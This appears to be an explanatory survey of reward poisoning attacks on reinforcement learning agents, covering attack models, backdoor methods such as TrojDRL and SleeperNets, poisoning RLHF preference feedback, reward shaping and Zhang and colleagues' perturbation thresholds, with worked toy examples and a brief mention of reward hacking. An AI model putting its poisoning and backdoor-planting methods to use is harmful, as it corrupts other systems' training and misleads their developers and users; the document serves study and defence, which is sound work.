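# Reward poisoning attacks on reinforcement learning agents and the effect of reward magnitude

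## Reinforcement learning, rewards and what it means to poison them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. Whatever it acts on is called the environment, and the numerical scores it receives for its actions are called rewards. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, control robots, choose what a recommendation service shows and fine-tune large language models. In a reward poisoning attack, someone alters some of the rewards during training so that the agent learns something different from what it otherwise would have.

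### States, actions and rewards

At each step of training, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and the rewards. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

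*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a game small enough to solve by hand. It has five squares in a row, with a goal at the right-hand end. The agent can step left or right, but a step left from the leftmost square hits a wall, so the agent stays put. Each move gives a reward of −0.1. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the game.

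A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each state. The best policy here is to go right everywhere. The return is the sum of rewards, with later rewards weighted down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, an agent on square 3 that goes right twice receives rewards of −0.1 and then 1, so its return is −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8.

A Q-value is the return expected from taking a given action in a given state and then following a given policy. Q* is the Q-value under the best policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation, Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)], where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. We can compute every value in the game by working backwards from the goal.

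| Square | Q* of going right | Q* of going left | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (by the wall) | 0.458 | 0.312 | 0.146 |
| 2 | 0.620 | 0.312 | 0.308 |
| 3 | 0.800 | 0.458 | 0.342 |
| 4 (next to the goal) | 1.000 | 0.620 | 0.380 |

The margin is the difference in Q-value between the best action and a competing one. It is smallest by the wall, where a wrong move only wastes one step. An agent has to estimate the table of Q-values from the rewards it receives, so an attacker who changes those rewards can distort its estimates.

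### From experience to updates

A table of estimates is enough for five squares. A video game has far too many possible screens for that, so deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network.

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates Q-values. The one in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) takes in the last four frames of an Atari game and outputs one Q-value per action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one to explore alternatives. It stores the state, action, reward and next state from each step as a record in a replay memory, which held the latest million frames in those experiments. Training draws 32 records at random, computes the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) for each, and moves the network's output for the recorded action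 towards that target. Because the reward is added directly to the target, altering it shifts the target by the same amount, unless rewards are first clipped to a fixed range, as they were in those experiments. Training samples the same memory repeatedly, so one altered record can affect many updates before newer experience displaces it.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The network outputs a probability for each action, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers that of actions that turned out worse. Actor-critic methods add a critic, which predicts the return from each state. The critic's predictions are used to calculate an action's advantage, which estimates how much better than expected it turned out. The advantage is the reward collected over the next few steps, plus the discounted prediction for the state reached,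 minus the prediction for the starting state. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia et al., 2016) introduced asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), which runs many copies of the agent in parallel and learns from live experience without a replay memory. In A3C, a reward, whether true or false, directly affects the advantage of every action that preceded it in the same short stretch of play. In one-step Q-learning, such a reward directly affects only the action that earned it, and reaches earlier actions slowly, through repeated updates.

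*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a later actor-critic method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which collects a batch of experience with the current policy, estimates the advantages and makes several passes over the batch before collecting a new one. Repeated passes can change the policy too much, so PPO computes the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one and removes the incentive to move that ratio outside a band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with the band and −0.39 without it. The band restrains how far one bad batch moves the policy, but it does not clip the rewards, so a poisoned reward can still change the sign and size of an advantage.

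### What counts as reward poisoning

*Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) gives the usual definition, in which the environment produces a reward r, the attacker adds a perturbation δ, and the agent receives r + δ together with the true state, action and next state. The task itself doesn't change, and the agent is still judged by how well it does on the true rewards. Zhang and colleagues note that their framework also covers a teacher who adjusts rewards in the same way to help an agent learn the best policy sooner.

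Other attacks alter what the agent observes rather than its rewards. They perturb the state, such as a few pixels of a game frame, and typically exploit the sensitivity of neural networks to small changes in their input. Much of this work concerns agents that have finished training. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, adds small perturbations to the states that a trained policy receives to minimise its cumulative reward. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) perturbs the observations of trained agents working in teams. It aims to raise the team's safety cost, a separate score for unsafe behaviour, while preserving its reward so that the attack stays hidden. It limits both the number of agents whose sensor data the attacker can intercept and the size of each change. Such attacks can make an agent perform badly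 or unsafely while they last, but they don't change the policy, whereas reward poisoning changes the policy in ways that remain after the attack ends.

Reward poisoning can happen after training if the agent keeps learning from rewards while in use. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies agents that adapt to a new task from a record of recent interactions, without changing the network's weights. False rewards in that record mislead the agent at test time.

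An agent can also learn the wrong behavior without an attacker. If a designer rewards a chess program for capturing pieces, it may learn to capture them even when that loses the game. Researchers now call this reward hacking. The agent receives exactly the rewards the designer specified, but the specification is wrong. The term can be misleading in older literature, since *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) uses it for an attacker's manipulation of rewards.

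### The dimensions of an attack model

An attack model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can know and do. Results from different attack models are hard to compare unless one keeps track of which assumptions each result depends on.

**Knowledge.** A white-box attacker knows the task's dynamics and the learning algorithm. Zhang and colleagues also let the attacker read the agent's Q-values at every step. This makes the attack adaptive, because the attacker can fit each perturbation to what the agent has learned so far. A non-adaptive attacker uses only the current state, action and next state. Xu and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who sees each state, action and reward as it occurs, but knows neither the algorithm nor the dynamics and has no significant memory for learning from the past. They argue that this is the realistic case because developers often keep algorithms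 private and may not know the dynamics themselves. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) covers both cases. Its black-box attacker first estimates a model of the task from samples, then attacks as if the model were correct. White-box results are useful even where the assumption is far-fetched, because if an attacker who knows everything cannot succeed within a budget, an attacker who knows less cannot either.

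*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) sorts the literature by what the attacker alters: rewards, actions before they take effect, or the environment's dynamics. Many attacks alter more than one of these. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the agent sees a chosen signal, called the trigger. To plant one, Kiourti and colleagues insert the trigger into some training states and change the corresponding rewards. Their "strong" attacker may also replace the agent's actions.

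An attacker on live training must decide on each perturbation as the step happens, while one who tampers with a stored data set can see all the data first. Zhang and colleagues consider tampering with stored data the easier problem. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) adds an intermediate case, in which the attacker waits until an episode (one complete play of the game) ends and edits its record before the agent learns from it.

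An untargeted attack aims only to make the agent perform poorly, while a targeted attack aims to make it follow a particular target policy. That policy may cover just a few states. In the five-square game, for example, Zhang and colleagues' attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall whenever it stands on the leftmost square. A backdoor attacker wants the agent to behave as the attacker chooses when the trigger appears and to perform normally otherwise, and these two aims conflict.

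**Budget.** The poisoned fraction p is the share of training steps that the attacker alters; papers also write it as β or C/T. The perturbation size δ is the amount added to or taken from one reward, and Δ is the largest amount allowed at any step. The total perturbation is the sum of the absolute sizes of all perturbations, which is at most p × T × Δ over T steps. For example, an attacker who alters 1% of a million rewards by at most 2 each can change the rewards by a total of at most 20,000.

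A limit on one of these quantities may not restrict the others. Zhang and colleagues cap only the size, so their attacker may alter every reward. The attack in *SleeperNets* keeps to a fixed fraction, but its perturbations can grow arbitrarily large, which its designers name as its main limitation. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call a task attackable only if the total can grow more slowly than the number of training episodes, so that the average per episode shrinks towards zero. The size of a perturbation also has to be judged against the scale of the true rewards. A perturbation of 2 would outweigh any reward in the five-square game but would matter little in a task with rewards in the hundreds.

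| Attack model | Knowledge | May alter | Goal | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | White-box | Rewards, live | Target policy | Largest perturbation |
| Xu and colleagues | Black-box | Rewards, live | Low true return | Steps altered and largest perturbation |
| Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues | Both versions | Rewards, live | Target policy | Total perturbation |
| Kiourti and colleagues | Sees states, actions and rewards | States and rewards, sometimes actions, live | Backdoor | Few poisoned states, rewards within their normal range |
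| Rathbun and colleagues (*SleeperNets*) | Sees whole episodes | States and rewards, after each episode | Backdoor | Fraction of states poisoned |

### Where an attacker can reach the rewards

User feedback is the route most open to attackers. Recommendation services treat clicks, purchases and viewing time as rewards, and a chatbot may do the same with the user's apparent mood, so any user can send false signals. Zhang and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that a group of Twitter users corrupted shortly after its release. Tay is a loose example, because those users taught it offensive remarks rather than tampering with a numerical reward.

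In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fine-tune a language model on people's judgements of its answers, so false judgements act much as false rewards do. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes experiments in which small amounts of poisoned preference data planted backdoors or made models less helpful and truthful. Most such attacks assume that the attacker has privileged access to the training data. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) finds that ordinary users, who can only rate the answers they get, can also spread false information through a model with a small amount of malicious feedback. It also cites evidence that the absolute number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the training text. If the same is true of rewards, the poisoned fraction will understate the danger in very large training runs.

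Outsourced training gives an attacker much more access. A company that trains its agent on someone else's servers gives the provider access to every state, action and reward. Kiourti and colleagues model this situation with their strong attacker. Malware on the developer's own machine can give similar access.

An attacker who supplies the simulator can poison rewards only if the simulator computes them. Kiourti and colleagues' "weak" attacker supplies a tampered environment that controls both states and rewards. But in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe that widely used robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet only take in actions and return states, while the developer's own code computes the reward. The maker of such a simulator can neither read nor change the rewards. The researchers still planted backdoors by altering how the simulator carries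 out some of the agent's actions.

### Measures of changed behaviour

The loss of true return is the drop in the learned policy's return in the unaltered environment. It can't be measured from the rewards the agent receives under attack, because those include the perturbations. Xu and colleagues measure it for the best policy the agent found during training. In a backdoor attack, the loss should be close to zero when the trigger is absent. *SleeperNets* checks this with the benign return ratio, which is the poisoned agent's return divided by that of an agent trained without poisoning.

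Agreement with a target policy measures how far an attacker got the behaviour they wanted. Zhang and colleagues count the training steps at which the agent's Q-values still favour an action other than the target policy's in a state that matters to the attacker. They call an attack feasible if the expected count stays finite however long training lasts. A successful attack doesn't always lower the agent's return. Suppose the attacker wants the agent in the five-square game to walk into the wall on square 1 and go right everywhere else, and the agent learns to do exactly that. Starting from square 1, it never reaches the goal, and its return falls from 0.458 to −1. Starting from square 3, it still earns 0.8.

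Attack success rate is a metric for backdoor attacks. *SleeperNets* measures it by recording an ordinary episode, inserting the trigger into every observation and computing the probability that the agent takes the attacker's chosen action. A high rate is weak evidence of a backdoor if the agent favours that action anyway, so Kiourti and colleagues compare how often the backdoored agent and a normally trained agent take it. They also measure time to failure, the number of consecutive frames that must carry the trigger before the agent loses a life. When actions are continuous, such as the force on a robot's joint, the agent can't be expected to match the attacker's action exactly, so *Beware Untrusted Simulators* measures the distance between the two actions.

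## How an altered reward changes what the agent learns

### In Q-learning

A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate for each pair of state and action and corrects one estimate after every move. Zhang and colleagues write the update under attack as

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + δ + γ max Q(s′, a′)).

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the new target. One altered reward moves one estimate by αδ. If later rewards are unaltered, each further update of that estimate multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α.

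The error also spreads to other states, because the update for one state uses the highest estimate in the next. For example, an agent in the five-square game starts with correct estimates and a learning rate of 0.5. It steps right from square 4 to the goal and earns 1, but an attacker subtracts 1, so it receives 0. Its estimate for that move falls from 1.000 to 0.500, below its estimate of 0.620 for going left. The agent starts the next game on square 3 and always takes the action with the higher estimate. The attacker does not alter any later rewards.

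| Move | Reward | Best estimate in next square | Estimate for this move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 3, right | −0.1 | 0.620 | 0.800 → 0.629 |
| Square 4, left | −0.1 | 0.629 | 0.620 → 0.543 |
| Square 3, right | −0.1 | 0.543 | 0.629 → 0.509 |
| Square 4, left | −0.1 | 0.509 | 0.543 → 0.451 |
| Square 3, right | −0.1 | 0.500 | 0.509 → 0.429 |
| Square 4, right | 1 | game over | 0.500 → 0.750 |

The agent turns back from the goal twice before its estimate for going left on square 4 falls below 0.500. By then the error has spread to square 3, where the estimate is 0.429 for going right and 0.458 for going left. The next game also starts on square 3, and the agent steps back to square 2 twice before it heads for the goal. After that, going right again has the higher estimate on every square.

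The maximum in the update limits how much a lowered reward affects the values of earlier states. The estimate for going right on square 4 dropped by 0.500, but the best estimate on that square dropped by only 0.380, because going left was still worth 0.620. There is no such limit when the reward for the best action is raised, so the whole error passes to the previous state, multiplied by γ. If an attacker raises that reward on every visit, the value of a state k steps earlier on the agent's path eventually rises by γᵏδ. For a state ten steps earlier, the increase is 0.35δ when γ is 0.9 and 0.90δ when γ is 0.99.

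A single false reward changed behaviour here only because the learning rate was so high. To reverse the agent's preference on square 4, the learning rate α times the perturbation δ must exceed the margin of 0.380. This requires a perturbation of more than 0.76 at a learning rate of 0.5, and more than 38 at 0.01. With a small learning rate, each estimate is close to an average over many visits, so the effect depends on the average perturbation.

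### In an actor-critic method

In PPO, Schulman and colleagues build each advantage out of the critic's one-step errors. The error at step t is e(t) = r(t) + γV(s(t+1)) − V(s(t)), where V is the critic's prediction. The advantage of the action at step t is then

e(t) + (γλ) e(t+1) + (γλ)² e(t+2) + …

up to the end of the recorded stretch, where λ is a second discount between 0 and 1. An altered reward adds δ to one error. It therefore adds δ to the advantage of the action that earned it and (γλ)ᵏδ to that of the action k steps before.

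For their simulated robots, Schulman and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and λ to 0.95, so the effect of adding δ to one reward on earlier actions' advantage estimates shrinks by about 6% with each step back. The effect halves in roughly 11 steps and totals about 16δ over all the earlier actions. Increasing δ mainly extends the effect further back. If the true advantages are around 1 in size, a perturbation of 10 outweighs them for about 37 steps and one of 100 for about 75. Increasing δ does much less to the action that earned the altered reward, because PPO's objective gains nothing from raising an action's probability above 1.2 times its old value on one batch.

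Many of those earlier actions did not affect whether the agent reached the altered reward. The credit they receive tends to average out over many batches, because the agent reaches that reward just as often when it takes other actions instead.

The critic learns from the same false rewards. If every action in a state earns the same bonus, the critic's prediction for that state rises to match, and the bonus cancels out of the advantages there. The bonus still affects earlier choices, where it favours actions that lead to the state over actions that don't. If only one action earns the bonus, that action's advantage in the state also rises, because the critic predicts an average over actions, and this average rises by less than the bonus.

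### When the policy changes

Most agents choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, so only the differences matter. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, calls such policies advantage-based. A greedy agent, with or without a fixed amount of random exploration, changes its behavior only when a different action has the highest Q-value. A soft-max agent turns Q-values into action probabilities, which change gradually as the differences shrink.

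An action with a smaller immediate reward can still lead to a higher return. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) describes an attacker who tries to lower an agent's return by luring it towards the action with the smaller immediate reward. That action leads to a state with a much larger reward later, so the attack raises the agent's return instead.

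A simple task shows how the fraction of rewards perturbed and the size of the perturbations combine. It has one state, which repeats forever, and two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0.8, with γ = 0.9. An agent that always plays A has a return of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, which is Q* for A. Q* for B is the return from playing B once and then always playing A, which is 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8, so the margin between the two actions is 0.2.

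If an attacker raises a fraction p of B's rewards by δ, B's average reward becomes 0.8 + pδ and A's margin over B shrinks to 0.2 − pδ. B has the higher value when pδ exceeds 0.2. For instance, if pδ is 0.3, B's value is 1.1 / 0.1 = 11 and A's is 1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10.9.

| Share of B's rewards altered | δ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 20 |
| 5% | 4 |
| 10% | 2 |
| 20% | 1 |
| 100% | 0.2 |

An attacker who alters fewer rewards can make up for it by changing each one more, as long as nothing caps the rewards. The same rule applies in the five-square game. The margin for walking into the wall on square 1 is 0.146, so an attacker who alters 20% of the rewards for that move has to add more than 0.73 each time to make the agent choose it. General thresholds, which also account for perturbations in other states, are harder to derive.

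Here p is a share of B's rewards, not of all training steps. Suppose the agent explores by acting at random on 10% of steps. While it prefers A, it plays B on only 5% of steps, so altering a fifth of B's rewards means altering the reward on 1% of all steps. Once it has switched, it plays B on 95% of steps, and the attacker has to alter the reward on 19% of all steps to keep it there. If the attacker lowers a fifth of A's rewards instead, it has to alter 19% of all steps' rewards before the switch but only 1% after, because the agent then rarely plays A.

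Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues observed both patterns, but in their experiments the pattern depended on the task. In tasks classed as attackable under their theory, the perturbations shrank in later episodes as the agent's policy approached the target policy, while in tasks classed as robust they stayed large.

The product rule also describes averages, so it can miss the lasting effect of a rare but large perturbation. If the learning rate is 0.1 and an attacker adds 25 to a single reward for B, the estimate for B jumps from 9.8 to 12.3 and the agent starts playing B. Each update then uses B's own inflated estimate as the value of the next state, so the error fades by only about 1% per play. Without exploration, the agent plays B another 77 times before A looks better again. If this happened to one in a thousand of B's rewards, pδ would be 0.025, far below 0.2, but the agent would still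 spend stretches of training on the wrong action.

### Adding a constant to every reward

A large perturbation may leave the policy unchanged. If an attacker adds 5 to every reward in the two-action task, the Q-values rise to 60 and 59.8, and A is still ahead by 0.2. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) explain in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* that adding a constant b to every reward in a task that never ends raises every Q-value by b / (1 − γ). Zhang and colleagues prove that no attack with perturbations of at most Δ can keep Q-learning's estimates further than Δ / (1 − γ) from the true values, and that adding Δ every time reaches this limit. In a continuing task, this attack therefore distorts the values as much as possible without changing the best policy.

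The same holds when the attacker chooses steps at random. Adding the same δ to the reward on a random fraction p of steps, whatever the agent does, raises every expected reward by pδ, which is also a constant.

Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when the agent's actions affect how long an episode lasts, because the agent receives the constant more often in a longer episode. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a grid in which each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. If a shift turns that −1 into +1, the best policy is to avoid the goal. A much smaller shift is enough in the five-square game. With b added to every reward, stepping into the goal from square 4 gives a reward of 1 + b, while wandering forever is worth (b − 0.1) / (1 − 0.9). Wandering is better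 once b exceeds about 0.22, so a shift of 0.25 changes the best policy here, although a shift of 5 made no difference in the two-action task.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested how the sign of the reward affects agents that learn from demonstrations. The rewards came from a network trained to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's. When the rewards were always positive, the agents continued until the time limit in every environment and failed to learn the task. Always-negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. Where episodes could end in other ways, they were shorter but success rates were lower.

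A constant shift in reward can arise without an attacker. Knox and colleagues point out that if people compare stretches of behaviour of equal length, and their choices depend only on the total reward in each, then adding a constant to every reward doesn't change their choices. A reward function learned from those choices could therefore be shifted by any constant and still fit them equally well.

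Even when adding a constant to every reward preserves the best policy, it changes how the agent explores while learning. Neural networks usually start with Q-values near zero, and Sun, Han and colleagues show that adding b to every reward is equivalent to lowering those starting values by b / (1 − γ). A positive shift therefore makes untried actions look bad, so the agent sticks to what it knows, while a negative shift makes them look good.

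In the two-action task, suppose the agent has settled on B, its estimate for A is still zero and the learning rate is 0.1. It needs 36 exploratory plays of A to discover that A is better, or 54 if 5 is added to every reward. In a maze with a single reward at the far corner, Sun, Han and colleagues found that subtracting a constant from every reward sped up Q-learning considerably and worked better than a standard method that gives bonuses for rarely visited states.

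### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a much larger family of harmless perturbations in 1999. They were looking for extra rewards that would speed up an agent's learning without diverting it from its task. Carelessly chosen extra rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. An agent learning to ride a bicycle, given a bonus for progress towards a destination, learned to ride in circles and collect the bonus repeatedly.

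Their solution assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state. A move from s to s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out how the intermediate terms cancel over a whole episode, so the return changes by γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. The agent can't influence the first state, and if the task never ends and the potential is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. Every Q-value in a state falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the margins between actions stay the same.

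Suppose an attacker gives square 3 of the five-square game a potential of 100 and every other square a potential of 0. Moving onto square 3 now adds 90 to the reward, and moving off it subtracts 100. On the way from square 1 to the goal, the attacker alters two of the four rewards by a total of 190 in absolute value, while the largest true reward in the game is 1. On square 3, the Q-values are −99.200 for going right and −99.542 for going left, so the margin is still 0.342. If the attacker added the 90 without subtracting the 100, the agent would move back and forth between squares 2 and 3 forever.

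A constant shift of b is the special case in which every state has the same potential, −b / (1 − γ). This also explains why constant shifts cause trouble in episodes that end. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that the potential of the final state remains in the return, and the agent can influence which final state it reaches and when. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes how to fix this by setting the potential to zero at the last step. For a shift of 0.25 in the five-square game, that means adding 2.5 instead of 0.25 to the reward for reaching the goal, so that the agent loses nothing by finishing.

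Other rules for altering rewards lack this guarantee. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the converse of the theorem, that if an extra reward depends only on the transition and preserves the best policies in every task, it must be potential-based, apart from rescaling all rewards by a positive factor and adding a constant. A different rule may still be harmless in a particular task if its changes to the reward are too small to overcome the margins there.

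Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy but can change how long the agent takes to find it. Wiewiora proved that a Q-learning agent with this shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent that starts with the potential Φ(s) added to its estimates. When the agent has to find a goal, starting estimates that are too low can make the search take a number of steps exponential in the number of states and actions, while polynomial time is enough if the estimates are too high and the environment is deterministic. An attacker limited to this kind of perturbation therefore couldn't make the wrong policy optimal, but could make the right one very slow to learn.

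### Zero-mean noise

Random noise can change every reward greatly without changing any expected reward, as long as the noise averages zero for every action in every state. In the two-action task, the average reward would still be 1 for A and 0.8 for B. If the learning rate falls towards zero in the usual way, the effect of the noise on the values in a Q-table averages out.

With a fixed learning rate, the effect of noise on the estimates doesn't disappear completely. At a rate of 0.1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes an estimate fluctuate by about 0.23, slightly more than the margin between A and B, so the agent's preference would keep switching. At a rate of 0.001, the fluctuation is about 0.02.

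Noisy rewards can help an agent explore. In *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) add normally distributed noise to every reward and reduce it to zero as training proceeds. They prove that after one training step the noise leaves a network's average output unchanged in expectation but makes its outputs more varied, and argue that the agent therefore visits a wider range of states.

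They tested the method on nine simulated control tasks. In one, a robot hand manipulates an egg and earns a reward only for success. PPO scored 0.87 without the noise and 79.26 with it. When the same task gave continuous feedback on progress, the noise raised PPO's score only from 63.08 to 69.20. The final policies were similar across the three noise levels, though they warn that too much noise can misdirect the agent and make learning unstable. These agents finished training on true rewards, so the results don't show what happens if the noise never fades.

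Lasting noise that averages zero can still bias Q-learning, because the update takes a maximum over noisy estimates. Suppose two actions are equally good and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The larger estimate is too high in three cases out of four, so on average the agent overrates the state by 0.5. Later updates pass that error back to the states that lead to this one. If some states have noisier rewards than others, the agent may come to prefer the noisier ones.

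## How large a perturbation must be to change the policy

In the two-action task, the margin alone determines how large a perturbation must be to change the policy. Most tasks have many states, and an attacker can choose a different perturbation at every step. Zhang and colleagues derived thresholds that hold for any such attack on Q-learning, as long as no perturbation exceeds a cap Δ. Their attacker can alter every reward, so the thresholds don't depend on the fraction of rewards poisoned.

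### Thresholds from the margins

The thresholds are derived from the limit described earlier, which is that an attack cannot push Q-learning's estimates further than Δ / (1 − γ) from Q* in the long run. The proof compares the attacked agent with two imaginary agents that pass through the same states and actions. One receives the true reward plus Δ at every step, and the other receives the true reward minus Δ. In Q-learning, a higher reward or a higher estimate for the next state never lowers the new estimate, so the attacked agent's estimates stay between those of the other two. The imaginary agents are learning the original task with a constant added to or subtracted from every reward, so their estimates settle at Q* + Δ / (1 − γ) and Q* − Δ / (1 − γ).

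An attack can therefore lower the value of the best action in a state by at most Δ / (1 − γ) and raise the value of a competing action by at most the same amount, so it can close a margin of at most 2Δ / (1 − γ). If every margin in the task is larger than that, the agent still learns the best policy, which gives the first threshold, Δ1. Applying the same reasoning to the largest margin that a target policy has to overcome gives Δ2.

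For Δ3, the attacker starts from the Q-values they want the agent to learn and works out which rewards would produce them. In each state that matters to the attacker, the target action's value goes up by Δ / (1 + γ) and the values of the other actions go down by the same amount. That is enough to put the target action ahead if Δ exceeds Δ3. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the rewards:

R′(s, a) = Q′(s, a) − γ E[max Q′(s′, a′)],

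where Q′ stands for the chosen values. If no Q-value changes by more than x, the first term changes by at most x and the second by at most γx, so no reward changes by more than (1 + γ)x. With x equal to Δ / (1 + γ), every perturbation stays within the cap.

| Threshold | Formula | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Δ1 | (1 − γ) / 2 × the smallest margin between the best and second-best action in any state | Below it, the agent eventually learns the best policy |
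| Δ2 | (1 − γ) / 2 × the largest margin the target policy has to overcome | Below it, no attack can enforce the target policy for good |
| Δ3 | (1 + γ) / 2 × the largest margin the target policy has to overcome | Above it, some attack can enforce the target policy |

Δ1 and Δ2 differ when the target policy includes a mistake that greatly reduces the agent's return. Suppose the attacker wants the agent in the five-square game to go left on every square. The smallest margin is 0.146 and the largest is 0.380, so Δ1 is 0.0073, Δ2 is 0.019 and Δ3 is 0.361. With a cap of 0.01, the theory does not rule out the agent learning to walk into the wall on square 1, but it guarantees that the agent won't learn to go left on every square.

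### The gap between the bounds

In the two-action task, action A pays 1, action B pays 0.8 and γ is 0.9, so the margin is 0.2. If B is the target, Δ1 and Δ2 are both 0.01 and Δ3 is 0.19. The attacker actually needs a little more than 0.10. Lowering every reward for A by that much and raising every reward for B by the same amount makes B the better action. (The figure of 0.2 in the previous section was for an attacker who alters only B's rewards.)

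Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, studied fixed attacks of this kind, which always change the reward for a given action in a given state by the same amount. They showed that Q-learning then converges to the Q-values of the task with the false rewards, so the attack succeeds exactly when the target policy is strictly the best one in that task. In the two-action task, B's false reward must exceed A's. They also describe a "robust region" within which no fixed attack can enforce the target policy. Its radius is 1 − γ times the distance from Q* to the nearest Q-values that favour the target policy. Here that distance is 0.1, because both values could meet at 9.9, so the radius is 0.01, the same as Δ2.

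The lower bounds are loose in this task because they assume that an attacker can change the two Q-values independently. To raise B's value by the full Δ / (1 − γ), the attacker must also raise the later rewards, but the same rewards follow A, so A's value rises too. Only the immediate rewards can separate the two actions, so an attacker with a cap of Δ can close at most 2Δ of the margin.

Δ3 is too high for a different reason. At a cap of 0.19, the attack used to derive it raises B's reward by 0.19 but lowers A's by only 0.01, because it keeps both Q-values close to their true levels. The attack that works with a cap of only 0.10 lets both Q-values drop to about 9.

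The bounds move apart as γ approaches 1. When the target policy has to overcome the same margin, Δ3 is (1 + γ) / (1 − γ) times Δ2, or 19 times at γ = 0.9 and 199 times at γ = 0.99. In the two-action task with γ = 0.99, Δ2 would be 0.001 and Δ3 would be 0.199, though the attacker would still need a perturbation of just over 0.10.

The lower bound, Δ1, can be exact when actions lead to separate futures. For example, an agent might choose between two rooms, one with a reward of 1 per step and the other with 0.8, and stay in the room it chose. Training periodically returns it to the door, so it tries both. With γ at 0.9, the rooms are worth 10 and 8, the margin is 2 and Δ1 is 0.10. If an attacker lowers every reward in the better room and raises every reward in the other by the same amount, the agent's choice changes once that amount exceeds 0.10. Therefore, no formula that uses only the margin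 and the discount factor can give a larger lower bound that always holds.

Because the lower thresholds grow with the margins, Zhang and colleagues advise designers to choose rewards that make the best actions much more valuable than the others. Such rewards can be hard to design. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every threshold by ten, but this helps only if the attacker's cap stays the same. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the margins. Many tasks also contain a state in which the choice of action hardly matters, and a single such state brings Δ1 close to zero. The agent loses little by choosing wrongly there, so a low Δ1 doesn't necessarily mean that a small attack can do much harm. Protection against a specific target policy depends on the margins in the states where that policy would change the agent's action.

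Huang and Zhu show that an attacker who can alter rewards in only some states may be unable to enforce a target policy, however large the perturbations are. In the five-square game, for example, an attacker who controls only the rewards on square 4 can make the goal worthless. But they can at best make walking into the wall on square 1 tie with stepping right and coming back, because each of those moves has a reward of −0.1. Huang and Zhu also give a sufficient condition for success that depends only on the transition probabilities and the discount factor.

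### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The thresholds concern what an agent eventually learns, which could take a very long time. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compare how quickly the agent adopts the target policy under adaptive attacks, which respond to its current Q-values, and under non-adaptive attacks.

For the five-square game, with walking into the wall on square 1 as the target, the reported values are 0.0069 for Δ1 and Δ2 and 0.132 for Δ3. These are slightly lower than the 0.0073 and 0.139 implied by the Q-values given earlier, because the reported calculation also subtracts 0.1 from the reward for the last move, leaving 0.9 instead of 1.

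When a non-adaptive attack could change each reward by at most 0.2, the agent's policy differed from the target for an average of 9,430 of the first 100,000 steps. An adaptive attack with a cap of 1 reduced this to 30.4 steps, and a version refined by reinforcement learning reduced it to 13. Some of that improvement came from the higher cap. But when both kinds of attack had a cap of 2 and the game was lengthened from 3 squares to 12, the best non-adaptive attack took roughly exponentially longer as the number of squares increased, while the time for the adaptive attacks grew linearly.

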